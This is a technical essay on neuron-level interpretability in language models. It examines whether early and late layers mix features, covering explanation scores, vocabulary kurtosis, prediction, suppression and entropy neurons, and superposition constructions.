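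On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert who could revise each description after seeing its score. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with an untrained simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Both drops are larger than GPT-2 XL's entire average score, so the difference in scores between Llama and GPT-2 XL doesn't show whether Llama's neurons are easier to explain.

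Comparisons between layers of one model are safer, since every layer has the same explainer and simulator. Even so, the pattern across layers differs between models. Llama's average score falls only until layer 11 and then rises. Some of Llama's layers, including layers 14 to 18, also have score distributions with two separate peaks. The average for such a layer describes neither the neurons that the method explains well nor those it explains badly.

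The 2025 survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* reports that polysemanticity has led researchers to develop methods that give each neuron several descriptions. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) split a broad description from GPT-4o into separate conditions, group similar conditions, and keep one from each group. GPT-4o then revises each remaining condition up to five times, guided by the scores of earlier versions.

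The revisions raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer that Liu and colleagues tested. The version they compared against had the same number of descriptions but no revisions, so the gain came from revising rather than from having several descriptions.

The explanation score doesn't count a neuron's features, and the number of descriptions per neuron is only a rough count because the descriptions often overlap. That number averaged about 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 2 and 2.5 in two other models. One neuron in layer 5 of Llama has six descriptions, including one for the "#" that starts a Python comment, one for the first character of a line that starts a comment, and one for unfinished code. Another neuron has separate descriptions for the town of Rolla, for towns linked to notable institutions, and for towns in general. If a polysemantic neuron must respond to unrelated things,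 such as dice and poetry, this second neuron isn't polysemantic. Liu and colleagues also studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which probably excludes most neurons that detect rare phrases.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* compares several descriptions of a neuron with a single one in GPT-2 XL. It measures how reliably a neuron activates more on text written to fit a description than on ordinary text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single description by Bills and colleagues. This comparison favours PRISM because only the best of its five descriptions counts. Even with descriptions taken from other neurons, the best of five averaged 0.65. PRISM's average description also scored 0.65, almost the same as the single one.

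By this measure, descriptions were usually best in the middle of the three layers PRISM sampled, with Llama 3.1 8B as the exception. This is unexpected if scores fall from the first layers onward. However, the sample was small, and the methods differ. PRISM uses average activations, which favours context neurons, whereas Bills and colleagues chose excerpts by their highest activations and scored predictions token by token, which suits word detectors.

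## Do neurons in the last layers mix features again?

The evidence that neurons mix features again near the output is mostly indirect. Explanation scores in GPT-2 XL tend to fall with depth, but these scores are based on what activates a neuron, and many late neurons are easier to understand from their effect on the next-token prediction. A neuron that raises the probability of years might activate after "born in", "Copyright" and "the summer of". Someone who read only those texts could call it polysemantic, although it has a single effect on the prediction. Studies of output weights have found many late neurons that promote or suppress a narrow group of tokens, but in most of the models studied, these neurons make up a small minority of each layer.

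### Reading a neuron by its output

The unembedding matrix, W_U, is the final matrix that scores every possible next token. It has one row per token, and its scores are known as logits. Multiplying it by a neuron's output weights, as the 2021 study of feed-forward memories did, gives

z = W_U w_out

One unit of the neuron's activation adds z_t to the logit of token t, if we ignore the final normalisation and whatever later layers do with the neuron's output. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) show in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that a neuron with activation m multiplies the probability of token t by exp(m·z_t), after which the softmax rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

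As an invented example, take a stream with two dimensions, a vocabulary of four tokens and a neuron whose output weights are (1, 0).

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | (3, 1) | 3 |
| 1970 | (3, −1) | 3 |
| cat | (0, 2) | 0 |
| the | (0, −2) | 0 |

Suppose all four tokens start at 25% and the neuron's activation is 0.5. The logits of the two years rise by 1.5, which multiplies their probabilities by about 4.5 before rescaling. Each year ends up at 41%, and the other two tokens fall to 9% each.

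Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, so researchers summarise z with statistics. The most common is excess kurtosis, which is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest:

excess kurtosis = average of ((z_t − μ) / s)⁴ − 3

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logit effects. Subtracting 3 makes the score zero for a normal distribution. Skew is the same average with a third power instead of a fourth, and without subtracting 3. It is positive when the extreme effects are increases and negative when they are decreases.

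The next table gives both statistics for some invented neurons in a model with 1,000 tokens.

| Effect on logits | Excess kurtosis | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 years by 1 | 95 | 9.8 |
| Lowers 10 years by 1 | 95 | −9.8 |
| Raises 5 years and 5 kinds of fish by 1 | 95 | 9.8 |
| Raises 100 French tokens by 1 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Raises half of all tokens by 1, lowers the rest by 1 | −2 | 0 |

Kurtosis measures how few tokens a neuron affects, not whether those tokens are related. The neuron for years and fish has the same kurtosis as the neuron for years alone, and much higher kurtosis than the neuron for French.

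### Turning concepts back into tokens

The output reading is most reliable when no later layer can change the result. Elhage and colleagues used it on a one-layer model in which one neuron activates on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The neuron's output weights raise the logits of tokens that occur in random mixed-case strings and lower those of common English words, so its inputs and output both point to base64.

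Their examples of re-tokenization in larger models include the neuron that raises the probability of "rag" after "st", as in "stragglers", and one that activates on "n" and raises the probability of "app", as in "nappies". Such a neuron acts like an extra entry in the output vocabulary that is available only after certain tokens.

If late layers reverse what early layers do, they may also have too few neurons to give each word its own. A model has to be able to write roughly as many multi-token words as it reads, so if early neurons must each respond to several phrases, late neurons may each have to help write several. But a late neuron that helped write both "stragglers" and "nappies" would raise the logits of "rag" and "app" together whenever it was active. This might do little harm if "app" is rarely a plausible continuation of "st", but the same neuron couldn't easily help write two words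 whose next tokens compete in the same context.

The examples don't show how common such sharing is, and Elhage and colleagues found them in models whose activation function favours a few large activations over a pattern spread across many neurons:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The SoLU activation function turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0) and shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The models then normalise the result, which can enlarge the small activations again, and the researchers suspect that this allows some superposition to return.

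Their interpretability ratings compare whole models, not layers. Evaluators rated 60 neurons from each model, an average of fewer than four per layer even in the 16-layer model, so the ratings can't show whether late neurons are harder to interpret than middle ones.

### How many concepts does an output vector promote?

In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues counted concepts by hand. They sampled ten random output vectors from each layer of the 16-layer Wikipedia model used in the 2021 study and of the 12-layer GPT-2. For each vector, an annotator looked at the 30 tokens with the highest logit effects and described any pattern that at least four of them shared.

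Vectors averaged 1.5 concepts each in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2. The 2021 study, which used the texts that activated each neuron, found 3.6 patterns per neuron in the Wikipedia model. Taken at face value, these results make neurons look simpler when judged by their outputs than by their inputs.

The two counts aren't directly comparable, though. A text can contain several overlapping patterns, such as a final word and a topic, while a single token gives an annotator much less information. Annotators spent 8.5 minutes on each vector but matched only 55% of the tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2. About 19 of the 30 top tokens of a typical GPT-2 vector fit no concept, and some of these could belong to concepts the annotators missed. The tokens do carry information, since the figures for random vectors were only 23% and 16%, respectively.

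In every layer, 40% to 70% of the tokens matched a concept in the Wikipedia model, and 20% to 65% did in GPT-2. The study reports the number of concepts per vector only as an average for each model, so it doesn't show whether vectors in the last layers promote more concepts than those in the middle.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared models that differ only in their random starting weights. They reasoned that a neuron is more likely to be monosemantic if different training runs produce neurons that activate on the same inputs, because two runs are unlikely to combine the same unrelated features by chance.

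They used five versions of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 98,304 neurons. For each neuron in the first model, they computed the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens. They took the best match in each model and subtracted the best match they could get after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. The average of these differences is the neuron's excess correlation:

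excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, while noting that no principled threshold exists. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons met this threshold, or 1.27% of the total, although the paper's text gives 1.23%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

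Before the activation function, a universal neuron's values are usually negative, with occasional large positive ones, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific feature. Other neurons' values are roughly normally distributed, which is consistent with each neuron adding up many weak influences but doesn't prove that these neurons are polysemantic.

Most universal neurons that respond to a single word or word piece are in the first two layers. Neurons that respond to the previous token are most common in layers 4 to 6, and neurons for grammatical features such as plurals and negation are spread throughout the model. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons have a clear effect on some part of the output vocabulary.

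*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons, which recur in separately trained models, over the course of training. Their number grew steadily, notably in deeper layers, and those in the later layers were especially likely to remain universal. This is mild evidence against heavy mixing near the output, because arbitrary mixtures should differ between runs. But only about one in 80 neurons in GPT-2 medium is universal, and the rest could be highly polysemantic.

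### From promoting tokens to suppressing them

Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons, universal or not, by their effects on the logits. The effects of prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skew, so these neurons promote a small group of tokens. One raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. The effects of suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew, and one of these neurons lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. Partition neurons affect most of the vocabulary, such as one that promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't.

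In all five versions of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the model, and suppression neurons become much more common at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues tested the Pythia models to check that the pattern wasn't caused by GPT-2's use of the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out.

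Geva and colleagues (2022) found a similar change in the last layers using a different method. In each layer, they took the ten neurons that contributed most to the residual stream and measured their effect on the score of the token ranked highest at that point. The average effect was zero or positive in most layers. In the last two layers of a 24-layer GPT-2 and the last three of the Wikipedia model, some of these neurons strongly lowered that token's score.

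The inputs that activate a suppression neuron can be misleading about what it does. For example, a neuron that suppresses years activates much more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think it activates when a year is plausible but not certain, and so helps to calibrate the prediction. The neuron's role is easy to state once one knows which tokens it suppresses, even though the texts that activate it could be about almost anything.

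Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, place these neurons in a four-stage account of how GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models work. The model first detokenizes its input, then builds features from the context (feature engineering), converts them into predictions (prediction ensembling), and finally removes features and candidate tokens that are no longer needed (residual sharpening). They call the evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy.

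Their evidence for the third stage comes partly from applying the unembedding to the residual stream after every layer, as if the model ended there. The result gets little closer to the final prediction in the first half of the model, then approaches it quickly as prediction neurons appear. The number of prediction neurons peaks at about 85% of depth, and suppression neurons are densest in the last few layers.

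Prediction and suppression neurons are often a minority even where they are common. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of a layer's neurons are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. Lad and colleagues report that these densities are 5 to 8 times those in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times those in Pythia. That implies at most about 3% prediction and 5% suppression neurons in GPT-2, and about 5% and 8% in Pythia. The other neurons may promote a single broad group of tokens, which would give them low kurtosis, or several unrelated groups.

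### Ensembles or mixtures?

Late neurons also seem to work in groups. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing", using the activations of 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons. Every probe that combined several of the best neurons did better than any probe on a single neuron. Probes on some combinations of prediction neurons were more accurate than the model's own top prediction.

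They interpret this as ensembling, where each neuron gives an imperfect estimate and the errors partly cancel. But a combination of polysemantic neurons would also do better than any single one, as with the three "social security" neurons in Pythia.

Gurnee and colleagues face a similar ambiguity with apparent duplicates, neurons in the same model that respond to the same thing. These could be members of an ensemble, or polysemantic neurons that share a frequent feature but differ in their rare ones. Very few have nearly identical weights, which fits both explanations.

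Cases where the "ing" neurons activate but "ing" doesn't follow could help show whether the neurons form an ensemble or are polysemantic. If they form an ensemble, most of these cases should occur where "ing" was a reasonable guess, as after "He kept walk". Polysemantic neurons should also activate where "ing" was never plausible, each on different kinds of text.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

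Some neurons in the last layer barely change the relative scores of any tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 medium that had the 15th largest weights in the model, but its effects on the logits varied less between tokens than any other neuron's. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that did nothing useful would be unlikely to keep them. Increasing the neuron's activation made the model less confident but changed the correct token's rank little. They called it an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of how spread out probabilities are.

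Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how entropy neurons work. Before applying W_U, the model divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. An entropy neuron adds a large vector in a direction that W_U maps almost to zero, so the vector has little direct effect on the logits. But it increases the standard deviation, which shrinks all the logits together.

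Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The order is unchanged, but the model is less confident.

Stolfo and colleagues studied six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small. These neurons write almost entirely to about 12 of the residual stream's 768 directions, which the unembedding matrix W_U maps to nearly zero. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B. One of the GPT-2 neurons becomes more active when a passage repeats. When they prevented this increase during the second copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from assigning too much probability to the repetition continuing.

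For a neuron that affects all logits almost equally, the top tokens would be close to arbitrary, and the texts that activate it most could be repeated passages on unrelated subjects. Neither would identify the neuron's role, and an annotator might well call it polysemantic or meaningless.

The same study describes *token frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. These neurons affect the whole vocabulary, so a search for neurons that affect only a few tokens could miss them.

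Other specialised neurons are also hard to recognise from their top tokens. In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues found output vectors in the upper layers that promote unlikely tokens, mainly when the input is very short or the next token is easy to guess. They suggest that these vectors leave the leading candidates in place, so their top tokens reveal little about their purpose. Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons that effectively switch off an attention head in the next layer by directing its attention to the first token of the text, from which most heads copy very little. Several of these neurons are in the second half of GPT-2 medium.

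### Does kurtosis show mixing in the last layers?

The layer-by-layer results in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) seem to count against late mixing. The paper proposes that high vocabulary kurtosis is a sign of monosemantic neurons. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, the median kurtosis of output weights starts near zero and rises sharply early in training. It ends up highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. Several other model families show a similar pattern.

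Avrahamy and colleagues tested the measure on neurons that earlier work had found to promote a single concept. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B. But the random neurons came from the same layers, so this supports comparisons within a layer more than between layers.

Kurtosis also depends on how well a layer's output matches the vocabulary. Early neurons may write in directions that only later layers can use, so an early neuron with a single clear feature could still have a kurtosis near zero. The high values in the final layers could reflect their closeness to the output as much as a lack of mixing. A neuron that mixes features by promoting two small, unrelated groups of tokens would also have high kurtosis.

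Avrahamy and colleagues also developed ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weights into parts. Starting from the neuron's weight vector w, it searches for a vector v that is close to w but has high vocabulary kurtosis, by minimising

−λ log(1 + kurtosis(v)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

λ sets the balance between high kurtosis and closeness to w. The method then hides the tokens most responsible for v's kurtosis and searches again. Each v found this way is called a vocabulary channel. One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, has separate channels for "ride", "platform" and "school" in its input weights.

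The channels don't show how many features a neuron has, because the researchers stop after 50 rounds for every neuron and don't try to estimate how polysemantic it is. They do test how well the channels of different layers explain what activates the neurons.

The first test measures faithfulness. A language model writes texts that fit a channel's description and texts that don't, and faithfulness is the share of channels for which the fitting texts activate the neuron significantly more. The second test measures completeness. A language model receives a text that strongly activates the neuron and five channel descriptions, four of them from other neurons, and completeness is how often it picks the right one. Chance level is 20% to 25% for faithfulness and 20% for completeness.

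| Model | Layer | Total layers | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 26 | 46.9% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 26 | 45.7% | 55.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8 | 26 | 45.2% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 26 | 46.1% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | 26 | 42.9% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 32 | 49.7% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 32 | 49.3% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 32 | 70.9% | 55.1% |
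| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 32 | 57.5% | 49.3% |

Layer 24 of Gemma has the lowest scores in that model on both of Avrahamy and colleagues' tests, although they emphasise the strong results in middle-to-late layers. Neurons in layer 24 could have more features than the method finds, or inputs that don't correspond to particular tokens. But it is the only layer tested in the last quarter of either model, which isn't enough to establish a trend, and Gemma's faithfulness scores are all close together.

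The study also shows that a neuron can mix features in both its inputs and its outputs. Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B activates positively on text about opposites, such as comparison operators in code, and this promotes "negative" and "positive". It activates negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", which reverses the output vector and promotes "until" and "wasn't". The neuron can have these two distinct functions because gated MLPs allow large activations of either sign.

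### Three ways to interpret the late layers

If late neurons are more polysemantic than middle neurons, the texts that activate them should include groups that share neither a topic nor a plausible next token. Their output vectors should also promote more unrelated groups of tokens than those of middle neurons. Neuron 9005 fits this description, but it is only one neuron and is about 70% of the way through its model. Greater polysemanticity would produce the lower explanation scores and the weak results in Gemma's layer 24, but so would a shift towards inputs that are harder to describe. No result above directly compares the number of features in middle and late neurons.

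Another possibility is that late neurons are organised by output, so descriptions of their inputs miss what their activating texts have in common. If so, sorting a neuron's activating texts by what could come next should reveal a pattern, and output descriptions should become more useful with depth. The neurons that suppress years fit this view well, as does the 2021 finding that the top token of a neuron's output vector begins to match the actual next token only in the upper layers. But this view accounts for few neurons so far. If prediction and suppression neurons make up less than a tenth of a late layer in GPT-2, they can't by themselves explain the layer's low average explanation score.

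A third view is that the last layers contain several distinct kinds of neuron, which no single score describes well. If so, their weights should form separate clusters, and intervening on each kind should have different effects. This view has the best support, because entropy neurons differ from prediction neurons in both respects. It is also compatible with the other two views, since some kinds may be organised by output while the large unclassified group is highly polysemantic.

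The common account's claim about late layers depends mostly on that unclassified group. To test the claim directly, researchers could take random neurons from middle and late layers and collect texts from across each neuron's full range of activations, not only the strongest. They could then group the texts by both topic and likely next token, and count how many unrelated groups remain for each neuron. Late layers mix features again only if this count is higher in late layers than in middle layers.

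## Why would early layers pack features together and middle layers separate them?

Gurnee and colleagues explain the pattern by the kinds of features that different layers compute. Early layers detect n-grams, which far outnumber neurons and so have to share them. Sharing causes few errors because an n-gram is either present or absent, only one of a given length can end at each token, and a neuron can detect it sharply. Middle layers compute context features, such as "this text is French", which are common and useful enough to justify a dedicated neuron. Sharing would cause more errors for these features because they vary in degree and several can be present at once.

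There is a fairly good case for packing n-grams together, but a weaker one for giving context features their own neurons. Early neurons could also be more polysemantic for reasons unrelated to a shortage of neurons.

### Two kinds of interference

Two features that share neurons can interfere in two ways. In *alternating interference*, only one feature is present, and it is hard to tell which. In *simultaneous interference*, both are present, and it is hard to register both at the right strength.

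Suppose features A and B have directions of length 1 whose dot product is 0.5, and a later neuron detects A by taking the dot product of its input with A's direction. The result is 0 when neither feature is present, 0.5 for B alone, 1 for A alone and 1.5 for both. If the neuron then subtracts 0.5, applies ReLU and doubles the result, these values become 0, 0, 1 and 2. This removes the alternating interference, since B alone now gives 0, but when both features are present, A appears at twice its real strength. To fix this, the neuron would have to output 0 for both 0 and 0.5, and 1 for both 1 and 1.5, which a single ReLU or GELU can't do.

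How much this matters depends on how often the two features occur together. If they are independent and each is present at a fraction p of token positions, both are present at p² of positions and exactly one at 2p(1 − p).

| Features | Exactly one present | Both present |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each at 10% of positions | 18% | 1% |
| Independent, each at 1% of positions | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| Mutually exclusive, each at 1% of positions | 2% | 0% |

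The benefit of representing a feature is also roughly proportional to p, so as features get rarer, alternating interference stays in proportion to the benefit while simultaneous interference becomes negligible. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, independent features shared dimensions more when they were rarer. Gurnee and colleagues infer that sharing is limited mainly by simultaneous interference. Two different bigrams can never end at the same token, so simultaneous interference between them is zero.

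### Storing exclusive features on a circle

Gurnee and colleagues give a construction that stores any number of exclusive yes-or-no features in two dimensions and recovers them without error. It places the n features at equal distances around a circle of radius α, so that feature i has the vector

wᵢ = α (cos(2πi/n), sin(2πi/n))

When feature i is present, the store contains wᵢ. To check for feature j, a neuron takes the dot product with wⱼ, adds a bias b and applies ReLU:

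ReLU(α² cos(2π(i − j)/n) + b)

This should equal 1 when j = i, which requires α² + b = 1. It should equal 0 for every other j. The largest wrong value comes from the two neighbours on the circle, so it is enough for the bias to cancel that one:

b = −α² cos(2π/n)

Substituting this into the first condition gives

α² (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1

(A larger circle with b = 1 − α² would also work. These equations give the smallest one.)

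For five features, α² is about 1.45. When feature 1 is present, the dot products with the five vectors are 1.45, 0.45, −1.17, −1.17 and 0.45. Adding the bias of −0.45 and applying ReLU gives 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, as required.

| Features n | Radius α | Bias b | Bias × radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 | −9.7 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 | −11,400 |

With more features, the neighbours lie closer together, so the circle has to grow to keep the right answer a full unit above the wrong ones, and the bias has to become more negative. The circle's radius is also the norm (length) of each neuron's input weights. Large input norms with large negative biases could therefore indicate that a layer reads from closely packed features. Gurnee and colleagues give cos(2π/n)/(cos(2π/n) − 1) as the product of bias and norm, but this formula is the bias alone. The true product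 is the bias multiplied by the norm, α, and it also falls as n grows, so their conclusion stands.

The construction fails if features can occur together. With ten features, for example, when features 1 and 3 are both present, their vectors add up to one that points at feature 2. The readout is then 4.24 for feature 2 and 2.62 for each of features 1 and 3, so the strongest signal is for a feature that is absent.

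It also fails for features that come in degrees. With ten features, a feature at strength t gives a reading of 5.24t − 4.24, so any strength below about 0.81 reads as zero. At a strength of 1.2, its two absent neighbours each give a reading of 0.85. Gurnee and colleagues cite consistent results from toy models. Networks trained on continuous features tended to put no more than five into two dimensions, while networks trained on yes-or-no features fit many more. But the yes-or-no features were also mutually exclusive, so these results don't show how much each property contributed.

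### The weights in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues calculated the product of input norm and bias for every neuron in their seven Pythia models. The early layers stood out for their large norms and large negative biases, as the construction predicts. This is the basis for their claim that the first 25% of MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

The circle shows how to store features that the model has already computed, and it assumes one neuron for each feature. They expect a similar method of removing interference to work with fewer neurons than features, and think that a crowded residual stream may go together with crowded neurons. But they describe the weights as suggestive evidence only, and accept that something other than superposition could have produced these weights.

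The assumption of one neuron per feature seems to me the biggest weakness in using these weights as evidence about polysemanticity.

In the circle construction, every neuron is monosemantic because neuron j responds only to feature j. A layer whose neurons each detect one feature could have these same weights if its input came from a residual stream with more features than dimensions. A neuron that detects a two-word phrase also needs a negative bias, as in ReLU(x + y − 1), to stay inactive when only one of the words is present. Neurons that almost never activate, like the silent ones in OPT's early layers, could also have large negative biases.

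A construction with polysemantic neurons gives the measure some support. In the circuit by Hänni and co-authors that computes "A and B" for many pairs at once, each neuron has a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 on each of its inputs. If every input has its own coordinate, the weights of a neuron with s inputs have a norm of √s, so the product of bias and norm is −√s, which is −2 for four inputs and −10 for a hundred. The product therefore falls as the number of features per neuron grows, although far more slowly than on the circle.

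The weights provide even less evidence about the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues note that a model might combine features that are less binary or less exclusive than n-grams in ways that barely affect norms and biases. Context features are of this kind, so a middle layer could pack many of them into shared neurons without standing out on this measure.

### Are n-grams numerous, exclusive and easy to detect?

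A shortage of neurons can't explain the difference between early and middle layers unless their features also differ in how easily they can share neurons. Every layer of a Pythia model has the same width. There are billions of possible bigrams, far more than the 16,384 neurons in a layer of Pythia 6.9B, and people, places and topics probably outnumber a layer's neurons too.

A shortage of neurons doesn't always lead features to share them, either. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network had to compute a simple function of 100 features with 50 neurons. Trained on squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. Losses that penalized large errors more heavily made performance more even across features. With a fourth-power loss, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.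 These features were continuous and could occur together, so n-grams may behave differently. Still, an early layer with too few neurons could ignore most rare phrases.

N-grams are mostly mutually exclusive. N-grams of different lengths can end at the same token, as "social security" and "the social security" do, but these are closely related. The unrelated phrases that early neurons combine, such as "prime factors" and "International Coven", can't end at the same token.

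A neuron that responds to several phrases is less likely to detect each one sharply. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts on how a language model recalls facts, gives the example of a neuron that responds to both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan". Let m, j, t and d be the inputs the neuron gets from "Michael", "Jordan", "Tim" and "Duncan", and θ the threshold above which it activates. Then m + j and t + d are both greater than θ, so all four inputs add up to more than 2θ. At least one of m + d and t + j must therefore also be greater than θ, so the neuron also responds to "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan", a mistake that only other neurons can correct.

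In the same series, Google DeepMind researchers also tested whether individual early neurons detect pairs of tokens. They studied how a model recalls an athlete's sport from a two-token name, and narrowed the process to MLP layers 2 to 6, which gave the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of names. Cutting the connections between these layers clearly reduced performance, especially cutting those from layer 2. If each neuron combined the two names by itself, the layers wouldn't need one another's outputs.

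A second test measured how much of the combining happens inside the neurons that pass on the sport. For a first name A and a surname B, the researchers calculated

excess = E(A and B) − E(A only) − E(B only) + E(neither)

where E is the average activation. The excess is zero for a neuron that only adds up evidence from the two names, and positive for one that responds specifically to the pair. The neurons' own nonlinearities typically accounted for only about 23% of the total effect, which suggests that earlier layers had already done much of the work. The researchers warn against relying too heavily on such a complicated experiment. But if detecting a name takes several layers, some early neurons compute intermediate steps that may not correspond to any phrase at all.

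### Could mixing be useful in itself?

The same researchers propose a function for these intermediate steps. Adding the vectors for "Michael" and "Jordan" gives Michael Jordan a representation similar to Michael Smith's, although a shared first name is little help in predicting which sport someone plays. Under their *hash and lookup* hypothesis, early MLP layers give each full name a representation nearly unrelated to the others, and later layers use it to look up facts about the person. A neuron involved in the first step would probably respond to an arbitrary-looking set of token combinations, no matter how many neurons the layer had.

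To test this, they compared the average MLP output for two known names, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, with the average after swapping the surnames. A linear layer would give the same average both times. On a scale where 0 means the same average and 1 means the swapped names are no more similar than arbitrary unknown names, most layers scored 0.6 to 0.7. The same layers with randomly shuffled weights scored only 0.2 to 0.4, so training had made them better at separating names that share tokens.

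The strict version of the hypothesis is false, because the early layers also carry information about the sport. A linear classifier could identify the sport from the summed token vectors 50% of the time, against 33% by chance. Its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with the largest gain between layers 4 and 5.

Layer 5 contains a neuron that is usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Fixing it at its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The researchers think the neuron probably isn't monosemantic, even though it looks like a dedicated lookup neuron, because it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping".

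Some mixing would also appear without any training. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and co-authors proved that a linear readout of a suitable random one-layer network can recover the AND of any two inputs from a large set. So early neurons could each respond to many unrelated bigrams, and a few together could identify one bigram, even if training didn't arrange them for that purpose.

### Do context features need their own neurons?

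Many context features are as mutually exclusive as n-grams. A passage is rarely in both French and German, and a file is rarely in both Go and Java. French text and Go code also rarely appear together, so a neuron that responded to both would have little interference between them. If exclusive features can be combined without much interference, we should expect a model to combine these context features too.

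Other context features do occur together, as "French" and "legal" do in a French legal document, but co-occurrence doesn't always favour separate neurons. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which correlated features have overlapping directions and help reconstruct one another.

The argument from degree is more convincing. A model can recognise "social security" from two tokens, but it has to combine many small clues to detect that a text is French, so its internal signal for French may be more like a probability than a yes or no. The circle example shows that such signals are hard to recover when many features are packed together.

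The argument from value has a more precise form in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, which measures how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

This *capacity* is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each of two features pointing in opposite directions, and 2/5 for each of five features evenly spaced around a circle. The total can't exceed the number of dimensions. Training should give extra capacity to whichever feature would reduce the loss most, so features share dimensions only when a little more capacity for any of them would reduce the loss equally. In the paper's toy model, the most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between can share.

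Sharing in that model also requires features with a kurtosis above 3. For a yes-or-no feature with probability p, the kurtosis is

1/(p(1 − p)) − 3

which is above 3 whenever p is below about 21%. A feature that marks 5% of text as French has a kurtosis of 18 and easily qualifies. In this model, then, French would get its own dimension only if it were important enough.

The French feature may well be important, given how much worse the smallest Pythia model predicted French text without its French neuron. But the theory applies to features rather than layers, so it predicts a few dedicated neurons and many shared ones in any layer that computes both important and unimportant features. That should include early layers, since some words are extremely common. To explain a difference between layers, we must also assume that the important features are concentrated in the middle, and the theory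 gives no reason for that.

Gurnee and colleagues also note that even an important feature probably has rare features that seldom occur with it, and these could share its neuron with almost no interference. For example, a neuron that detects French might also detect a rare English phrase. The theory therefore doesn't clearly predict that context neurons are strictly monosemantic.

### Mixing without a shortage

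Toy models give some support to the idea that a shortage of neurons causes them to mix features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks with more neurons had more monosemantic neurons, and a large fraction were monosemantic even before neurons outnumbered features. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after adding neurons had almost stopped improving the loss. The paper suggests that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons, but describes this view as weakly held.

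The chance overlaps that Lecomte and co-authors describe in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* could also leave early layers more mixed than middle ones, even if both had neurons to spare. If random starting weights put two mutually exclusive n-grams on one neuron, the overlap does little harm, so training would do little to undo it. An overlap between two features that are often present together causes frequent errors, so training would tend to separate them.

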